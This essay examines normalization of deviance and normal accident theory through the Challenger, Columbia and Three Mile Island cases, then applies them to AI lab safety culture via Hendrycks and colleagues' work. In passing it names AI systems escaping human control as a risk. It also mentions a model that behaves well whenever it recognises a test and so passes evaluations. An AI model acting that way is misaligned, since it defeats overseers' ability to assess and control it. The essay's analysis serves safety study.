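# Normalization of deviance and safety culture in AI labs

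## Why did NASA keep flying shuttles with known faults?

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards as normal because none has yet done visible harm. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan named it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though engineers had been finding damage in shuttle booster seals for more than four years. The seven astronauts aboard died. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven to a different fault with a similar history. People now compare NASA with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because the labs must also repeatedly decide whether a fault they have seen but do not fully understand is safe to accept.

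### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was there in case the primary ring failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so the standard for the joints was no contact.

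In a 1977 pressure test, before the first flight, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, loosening the seal instead of tightening it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to them. Thiokol thought the effect would cause no significant problem.

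Vaughan found that the same sequence kept recurring once the shuttle was flying. A sign of danger appeared, and the engineers formally acknowledged it, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and signed the papers. The shuttle flew and came back, and the next decision started from the new baseline. The commission's flight records show how far the baseline moved.

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Damage found afterwards | Response |
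|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 Nov 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| 41-B | 3 Feb 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion on two primary rings | NASA accepted "some" erosion on later flights |
| 51-C | 24 Jan 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Soot past primary rings; first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol: "not desirable but is acceptable" |
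| 51-B | 29 Apr 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary ring that never sealed, with 0.171 inch gone; 0.032 inch gone from the secondary | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |
| 61-A | 30 Oct 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Soot past primary rings | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 51-L (Challenger) | 28 Jan 1986 | 31°F (−1°C) | Shuttle and crew lost | |

The engineers did real analysis at each step. After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inch cut away. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. This analysis also shifted the focus from why gas was reaching the rings to how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal.

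Flight 51-B should have ended that argument, since the erosion was nearly double the supposed maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, and on this flight it did not. The engineers attributed this failure to the leak check before launch, which used 100 pounds per square inch and could miss a bad ring because the putty in the joint held the pressure. They raised the pressure to 200. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

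The leak check contributed to the damage by blowing holes in the putty, through which hot gas shot onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 psi, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Rogers Commission that they had understood the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it assured them that the rings could seal.

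### Three causes

Vaughan attributes this history to three factors working together, one of which she calls the production of culture. Decision by decision, the engineers and managers who worked on the joint built up a shared view of what counted as normal, and their past decisions to accept the joint became evidence for accepting it again. Mulloy's testimony reflects this reasoning. He said a launch constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew with every damaged ring that came back.

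This small group worked within what Vaughan calls the culture of production. Engineers generally expect problems with new machines and accept some risk. NASA had also promised Congress a cheap vehicle that would fly often, so cost and schedule had become ordinary parts of an engineering decision. This is production pressure, which means pressure to meet schedules, budgets or release dates, whether or not a rival causes it. The pressure was there from the beginning. When NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, its selection officials ranked the firm's design last of four but decided that its low price outweighed the technical criticisms.

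The remaining cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. In February 1985 Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis of the damage on 51-C and named cold as a factor. The version that went up to Marshall's shuttle projects office was 18 pages long, but by the top-level review nine days later it had been reduced to a single chart. The chart left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped counting the secondary O-ring as a dependable backup more than two years before. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, later discovered that the anomaly-tracking system had never sent him the erosion problem because Marshall had stopped classing erosion as an anomaly.

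### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers in Utah arranged a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site in Florida. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Roger Boisjoly, the seal specialist, said that using cold rubber to fill the gap would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol's bench tests supported him. At 100°F, a ring kept contact with moving metal; at 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds; at 50°F, it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

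Marshall's managers criticized the argument. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. Someone pointed out that 61-A, which flew at 75°F, had also come back with soot behind a ring. Boisjoly said he could not quantify his concern when asked to.

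Vaughan considers this exchange decisive. Under NASA's rules, engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, and a judgement about how black the soot looked did not qualify. Thiokol's people had followed these rules for years and used them to justify earlier flights. They now had to overturn their own precedents in a few hours with handwritten charts.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the commission, and he recognised afterwards that this reversed the usual rule that the contractor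 had to prove it was safe to fly. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch, and nobody spoke up when a Marshall manager asked for dissent.

None of the top launch officials heard about the argument. Mulloy thought it was a matter for his own level and had been settled there. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the cause to a failed joint in that booster.

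Vaughan's account needs a qualification, because although the engineers lacked a number for the risk, the flight records contained better evidence than they used. When discussing temperature, the participants looked only at flights with damage, which were spread across warm and cold days. The Rogers Commission made a comparison that nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made, by including the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

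### What 24 safe flights could show

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were enough to rule out only a high failure rate. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe returns is then (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is 0.117. So after 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was still about 12 per cent per flight. A shuttle with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would complete 24 flights without a loss 79 per cent of the time.

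The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A run of 24 safe flights is weak evidence for either estimate over the other, because it is nearly certain on the managers' figure and quite likely on the engineers'. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss. By the time Columbia was destroyed, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

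The sum also flatters the shuttle by treating all flights alike. Twenty launches in mild weather say little about one at 31°F.

Feynman also objected to how officials described safety margins. They claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third as deep as an O-ring could withstand. He compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a crack would mean that the design had failed, not that the bridge had a safety factor of three.

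Feynman then looked for the same habit elsewhere in the shuttle and found it in the main engines. The original rule was to certify a part for half the time that two samples had survived in testing, and civil aviation practice counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA ended up letting blades run for as long as cracks had taken to appear, and counted only a complete break as a failure. He saw no such slow lowering of standards in the flight software. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would, and treated any error at that stage as a serious event. The software teams served the same launch schedule as everyone else, so production pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

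### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint and flew again in September 1988. The fault that destroyed Columbia was older than the Challenger disaster. Insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during ascent and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The design rules allowed no such debris, and parts of the heat shield were soft enough for a thumbnail to mark (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003). On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles. Foam came loose on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs.

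The change in attitude happened largely in the paperwork. When a large piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the problem without addressing why the foam had come off. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the shuttle may have escaped a burn-through only because a thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath. By 1990 reviewers were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. Another term, "in-family", covered problems that NASA had met before and believed it understood. After foam came off in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk while another said it was not a safety issue, and NASA kept flying the shuttle with both classifications in place.

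In October 2002 a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off a fitting called the bipod ramp and damaged a booster. NASA had treated every earlier foam loss it had noticed from this spot as a formal anomaly, but this time managers only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after the next two missions. At the review before the first of those missions, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam loss would not recur, but the board later found that the ramp had shed foam on about one flight in ten. A delay would also have disrupted a major management goal, which was to deliver a section of the International Space Station on schedule.

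Columbia was the second of those missions. It took off on 16 January 2003, and 81 seconds later foam hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day and asked for military pictures of the wing in orbit. Over the following days, a contractor's manager and then the engineers assessing the damage asked too. The engineers' computer model predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the tiles. They discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests. But those tests had used debris no larger than 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200.

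On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, reread the argument for flying after the October foam loss and called it "lousy" in an email. The next day she asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the engineers who were studying the strike. According to notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, she said that nothing could be done about any damage. The wing failed on re-entry on 1 February.

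### Why the reforms did not last

The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities, beyond the written rules, that determine how an organisation treats risk in daily work. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster, and in 1991 defined it as the attitudes and characteristics that make it an overriding priority to give safety issues the attention they deserve.

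NASA had written rules, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought it did not use them properly. The board described safety staff who did not speak up and a "pattern of acceptance" of foam problems without enough engineering to support it. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

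In 1986 the Rogers Commission called for a central safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office but let each space centre keep its own safety organisation, which reported to that centre's director. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that covers organisational causes, describes how the shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the 1990s and handed some safety oversight to contractors, while its launches became tied to the needs of the space station. The board found that by 2003 the old practices had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected behaviour. Reorganising NASA had not changed the budgets and promises that produced those practices.

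*History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, compares the Challenger and Columbia disasters as cases of normalization of deviance. Vaughan contributed to the chapter, so it is not an independent test of her theory. The record of the foam decisions is better evidence, because NASA staff wrote most of it before anyone knew how the flight would end.

### Culture or power?

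Vaughan argued against another explanation, amoral calculation, in which managers know the risk and accept it for gain. The Rogers Commission leaned somewhat towards that explanation. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to act. In *Theorizing Disaster* (2004), Vaughan writes that she began with a similar suspicion. She dropped it when she found that actions that looked like rule-breaking, especially the waivers, followed NASA's own procedures, and this conformity worried her.

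Charles Perrow, the sociologist known for arguing that some complex systems make accidents inevitable, praised Diane Vaughan's research in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, but objected that she gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. In his view, engineers had opposed the Challenger launch and their superiors had overruled them.

Vaughan's later paper *The Dark Side of Organizations* (1999) traces such failures to the links between an organisation's environment, its structure and the choices people make inside it. Power plays a part in her account, but mostly through earlier decisions by politicians and agency leaders, who set the budgets and the flight rate. By the time the resulting pressures reached an engineer in Utah, they felt like the normal conditions of the job.

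Vaughan has the better case for the years from 1981 to 1985. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, and it is hard to see calculation in a group whose strongest critic shared its basic judgement. The night before the launch looks more like Perrow's description. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer", against the views of its engineers. Lund's superior told him to think as a manager rather than an engineer, and no theory of shared culture is needed to explain why he complied. Even so, this does not establish amoral calculation. Mason and Mulloy both testified that they believed the seals had margin to spare. They had every reason to defend themselves after seven deaths, but Mulloy had made much the same argument by telephone the night before the launch.

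## Can any organisation avoid accidents in a complex system?

Engineers saw damaged O-rings and falling foam years before NASA lost either shuttle, so in principle NASA could have prevented both disasters. By contrast, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in certain systems, several small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are. He called this a normal accident, or system accident. "Normal" means that the danger is inherent in the system, though such accidents may still be rare.

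### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Tight coupling means a system has little slack. Its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, substitutes are scarce, and a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

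Engineers cannot plan for every accident in a complex system because its parts can fail in too many combinations. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and more than 41 billion possible sets of four. Most of these sets are harmless. In a linear system, each part affects only its neighbours, so engineers can rule out nearly all of them. In a complex system, they cannot tell beforehand which sets are dangerous, and they cannot test them all.

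| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | University |

Perrow expects normal accidents in systems, such as nuclear plants, where parts interact in unexpected ways and failures can happen too fast for anyone to stop them. A dam can also fail that fast, but engineers can understand how it fails. Unexpected interactions are common in universities, which can recover by finding another dean or reversing a bad decision.

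Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups and alarms. Perrow thinks this can make accidents more likely, because each added device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticize much of his theory but accept this point. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks, as the secondary O-ring did at NASA.

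Complex, tightly coupled systems also need two conflicting kinds of control. When failures interact unexpectedly, the operators closest to the equipment are the most likely to work out what is happening, so they need freedom to use their judgement. But when failures spread fast, there is no time for discussion and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system, so operators need to follow central orders. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system and accept that it would be less efficient.

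### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressurised water carried heat from the reactor core to a separate water circuit, which made steam for the turbine. Downer (2010) writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the accident began when moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves and cut off this second circuit's water supply. The backup supply should have taken over, but its valves were closed. A tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that showed this.

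The water around the core could now no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, however, so the core still needed water. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Its indicator light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

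Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started to replace it, but the operators cut them back. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank called the pressuriser. That level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill up, since they would then lose control of the pressure. Perrow points out that the designers had not considered that pockets of steam could mislead the operators this way.

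About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong, and the operators closed a second valve to stop the leak. More than half the core melted, but the containment building held. Perrow counts four failures: the loss of the water supply, the closed backup valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The operators could easily have handled any one of these on its own. Investigators blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency water, but the plant's owners had trained them to do that.

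### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they came to call high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts lists the first three in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Managers from all three met aboard a carrier at the start of the project and found that they faced much the same challenges.

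The aircraft carriers looked the least likely to avoid accidents. Young crews landed jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the Navy coped. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw a danger, without first asking a superior. The Navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and it often publicly praised those who were right. Training was continuous, and nearly everyone both gave and received it.

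Crews also checked one another constantly. For each landing, separate teams set the four engines controlling the cables that catch the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings over the radio. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong one. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 12 per cent for the shuttle after 24 safe flights gives about 3 in a million for each setting. The Navy could learn from its record because it repeated the same operation so often.

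Air traffic control relied more on stability. Controllers trained for a long time and seldom left their jobs, and fixed rules kept aircraft miles apart. In all three organisations, Roberts also credits several channels for urgent information and managers who step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

These organisations were hierarchical in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decision, whatever their rank. The Berkeley researchers therefore thought that an organisation could address Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control. This is easier on a carrier than at a reactor, though. A sailor who stops a landing usually leaves the pilot free to circle and try again, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island still had a hot core to cool after the reactor had shut down.

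### Sagan's test

Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on US nuclear weapons. The subject favoured the Berkeley school, because no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion and few organisations had stronger reasons to be careful. If the school was right, the records should have shown leaders who put safety first, backups that worked and staff who learned from their mistakes.

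Sagan found many close calls in the archives. He examined warning systems and weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The bomber had been circling an early-warning radar station there as a backup. If contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had crashed into the station, commanders in the United States would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

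According to Perrow, Sagan found that training was often ineffective and that the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, or learned the wrong lessons. Production pressure, the interests of rival groups and a "macho" culture took priority over safety. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He extended the theory by arguing that people's limited ability to process information and their loyalty to their own group make such accidents harder to prevent.

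Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Sagan's close calls could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its safeguards worked. Deciding between these readings requires checking what prevented a catastrophe in each case. At Thule, the bomber crashed on sea ice several miles from the base, but no safeguard determined where it came down. Sagan's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that these organisations had the habits of high reliability, but it is weaker support for Perrow's claim that a catastrophe is inevitable, since none occurred.

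Perrow argues that catastrophes are rare because several conditions must coincide to cause one. In 1984, gas from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were not, because a disaster on that scale also requires wind that carries the gas towards a crowd nearby, and no warning. Serious accidents can therefore be frequent even when there has been no catastrophe for a long time.

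### Objections to both schools

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins calls the concepts on which Perrow's theory rests "ill-defined" and says that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Scholars have disagreed about which accidents belong in that category. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Bhopal and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow says that neither was a system accident. He also admitted in *Normal Accidents* that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make his chart circular.

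Leveson and colleagues add that the chart does not match accident rates. Perrow rates commercial flying as complex and tightly coupled, yet it is very safe, while mining sits lower on the chart and is dangerous. Perrow can answer that his theory covers only one kind of accident, and that most mining accidents come from a single component failing. That answer is fair, but it means that any test of the theory must first sort accidents by kind, and scholars disagree on how to sort them. Complexity and coupling may be measurable within one industry. Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker, who measured both in petrochemical plants and found support for his theory.

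Downer defends the theory's narrow scope. He argues that if some accidents are unavoidable, it is useful to know that they exist, even if they are few and other theories explain the rest.

Roberts, one of the founders of the Berkeley research, concedes that most of it "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organisations because they seem reliable and then look for the reasons. Organisations that failed may have had the same habits. As a partial remedy, her colleague Gene Rochlin proposed choosing organisations by the demands on them, such as a public that will not tolerate failure, rather than by their record.

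The carrier study offers one useful comparison, from a ship whose training period the Navy cut by two weeks to save money. The researchers saw higher risks to the crew and equipment during the exercise that followed, which suggests that the training mattered, although this is only one ship. Rochlin and colleagues also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation that was slow to admit it was not ready, so production pressure could make even their best example less safe.

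A more damaging criticism, from Leveson and colleagues, is that the Berkeley school did not study the systems that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. Success in these places fits Perrow's theory. Diablo Canyon is a better counterexample, but one plant without a disaster is weak evidence against the theory.

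Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the lessons of high-reliability organisations would transfer to the space shuttle. Those organisations know their technology almost completely, whereas NASA was flying with more than 3,000 waivers on a little over 4,000 critical components. Dulac and colleagues recommend designing hazards out, with safer materials, simpler systems and looser coupling. They overstate their case when they complain that Perrow considered only backups, because he also recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. They and Perrow still disagree about whether engineers can make every dangerous system safe enough to keep.

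### Accidents with and without warnings

Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident, because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Downer explains the difference between Perrow and Vaughan in terms of warnings. Valves stick and tags cover lights in any large plant, and before a normal accident people cannot tell which few faults will matter. Normalization of deviance, by contrast, requires a fault that people can recognise, such as a burned O-ring.

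Perrow's theory only partly explains Three Mile Island. It explains why the operators could not understand their plant on the morning of the accident, but Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy better explains why nobody had told them what to look for. Three of the accident's four failures had happened before. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues in a memo that this could uncover a core, but the company did not pass the warning on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

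The two theories imply different remedies. An organisation that has grown used to a known fault can return to its original standard, review every exception it has made and give someone not responsible for the production schedule the power to stop work. These measures do little to prevent accidents caused by combinations of failures that nobody has imagined, and extra checks may make the system more complex. To reduce that danger, Perrow would simplify the system, add slack, make it smaller or move it away from cities. He would shut it down if a single failure could kill hundreds of people and none of these changes were enough.

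## What do Hendrycks and others conclude for AI labs?

Some researchers who warn about advanced AI have drawn on both theories. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or countries, AI systems that escape human control, and accidents inside the organisations that build AI. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and wrote for a general audience. They open their section on organisations with Challenger and argue that AI labs should expect accidents and prepare to contain them.

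### Accidents without rivals or malice

Hendrycks and his two co-authors argue that ending the race between AI labs would not end organisational accidents. They point to disasters that nobody intended and that, in their view, happened without competitive pressure. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by the time the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor without foreign competition. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people.

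AI is also harder to understand than reactors or rockets. Engineers design reactors from well-established physics and test the components to extremes, yet reactors still have accidents. AI developers have no comparable theory, cannot fully explain how their models work, and sometimes see new abilities appear in training without warning. Flaws can stay hidden long after a system seems finished. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years when researchers found a weakness that let amateurs defeat KataGo, a leading program. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a lab cannot prevent every accident, so it should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes.

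The example Hendrycks and colleagues give from an AI lab is a bug at OpenAI, which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The team was training a language model to continue texts in a positive tone. The training program rewarded text that human raters would like and subtracted a penalty if the output strayed too far from natural language. An edit to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training kept the model's English fluent while pushing it towards whatever raters would score lowest. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.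 Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the text as "hate-filled", a detail that is not in OpenAI's account of the bug.

This was a small normal accident, because two errors combined to give a worse result than the flipped reward would usually have given alone. It was not normalization of deviance, since nobody had seen the fault and accepted it. Ziegler's team suggested a remedy modeled on the "Andon cord" that workers in Toyota factories can pull to halt production. A similar device would have let any rater stop the training run, much as the Navy's rule let any sailor stop a landing.

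### Safety culture and layers of defence

Hendrycks and colleagues regard safety culture as one of the most important human defences. In a strong safety culture, staff see safety as a goal of their work instead of a constraint on it, and they can report problems without fear of retribution. Staff also need a questioning attitude to keep looking for errors in what everyone accepts. A security mindset goes further, with staff imagining how an attacker would make the system fail and taking "harmless errors" seriously because someone could exploit them or several could occur together.

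One example of weak safety culture that Hendrycks and others give is doubtful. They repeat a former launch officer's claim that the US Air Force once set the unlock codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this, according to the headline of the article they cite.

They also warn about alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because there are so many. NASA's problem was slightly different, since its engineers did react to the burned O-rings. A lab could likewise investigate every alarm and still normalise what it finds.

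Hendrycks and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean overstating a commitment to safety. A lab might advertise its dedication to safety while few of its researchers work on it, or present a model's better reasoning as better adherence to human values. To guard against this, they want labs to measure safety and general ability together, and to count work as safety progress only if it improves safety relative to ability. Training a model to please users, for instance, makes it less offensive but also more capable, so it may not reduce the overall risk. Knowingly safetywashing is closer to amoral calculation than to the normalization of deviance Vaughan described.

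Hendrycks and others apply the Swiss cheese model to the design of defences. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. An AI lab's slices include safety culture, information security, transparency, systems that detect unusual behaviour, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose three defences each miss one danger in ten. If they fail independently, only one danger in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one danger in 100 can defeat all three for the same reason, the combined failure rate is at least ten times as high. Each of Challenger's joints had two O-rings, and the cold stiffened both. Similarly, an AI model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass several kinds of evaluation.

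The Swiss cheese model also works poorly for accidents in which no part fails. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because sensors registered the unfolding of the legs as a landing, and the software then shut off the engines, as it was designed to do on touchdown.

### The recommendations

Hendrycks and colleagues make ten recommendations to labs.

| Recommendation | What a lab would do |
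|---|---|
| Red teaming | Hire outsiders to look for hazards and use their findings in release decisions |
| Affirmative demonstration of safety | Produce positive evidence that its plans are safe before it trains or releases a model |
| Deployment procedures | Widen access in stages, and hold back stronger models until current ones have proved safe over time |
| Publication reviews | Have an internal board check research for dangerous uses, and avoid open-sourcing the most powerful systems |
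| Response plans | Prepare for cyberattacks and for harmful behaviour by its own models |
| Internal auditing and risk management | Appoint a chief risk officer, and an audit team that reports to the board |
| Processes for important decisions | Have the chief risk officer review decisions to train or release, and make clear who is responsible |
| Safe design principles | Use layered defences, redundancy, loose coupling, separation of duties, and designs that fail in the least harmful way |
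| Information security | Match protection to the risk, eventually reaching the level of the best government agencies |
| Safety research | Assign it a large share of staff and budget, such as 30 per cent of research scientists |

Demanding affirmative evidence of safety would prevent the reversed burden of proof that Thiokol's Robert Lund described. The advice on deployment is riskier. Waiting gives problems time to surface, but a lab that treats a year without problems as proof that its next, stronger model is safe would be repeating Mulloy's argument from 24 successful flights.

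Hendrycks and others seem aware of this mistake, because they wrote a short story about it. A company's chief risk officer warns that its last model showed worrying hacking skills and that its safeguards will not be enough for a stronger one. The other executives reply that competitors do less, and the officer reluctantly signs. A hacker then uses the new model in a failed attack on a large bank, and the company fixes only the weakness he used. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive answers that last time "it turned out to be fine". The officer resigns, and terrorists later use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

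The story is fiction and proves nothing about real labs, but it is the closest Hendrycks and others come to describing normalization of deviance. It also exposes a weakness in their recommendations, because the company in the story had a chief risk officer who reviewed the decisions but could not stop them.

### What the authors took from Vaughan and Perrow

Hendrycks and others cite Vaughan's 1996 book when they write that NASA launched Challenger despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, but they never use her term "normalization of deviance". They come closest in a later section on how the different risks connect, where they write that ignoring present harms "normalizes them" and could lead to a "drift into danger", a phrase from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. That passage is about society growing used to harm from AI, rather than engineers growing used to a fault.

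Hendrycks and colleagues also explain Challenger differently from Vaughan. They blame "organizational negligence" and say twice that there was no competitive pressure, whereas Vaughan found people following NASA's rules under constant schedule pressure. The disagreement about pressure is mostly about wording. Hendrycks and colleagues mean pressure from rivals, and they also mention a "launch culture" in which keeping up the pace of flights had overtaken safety, which is a kind of production pressure.

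The charge of negligence is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account, in which NASA's engineers mostly took the care their rules required. The difference affects what a lab should do, because a negligent lab can improve by following its procedures, but NASA's procedures themselves let the fault pass from one review to the next.

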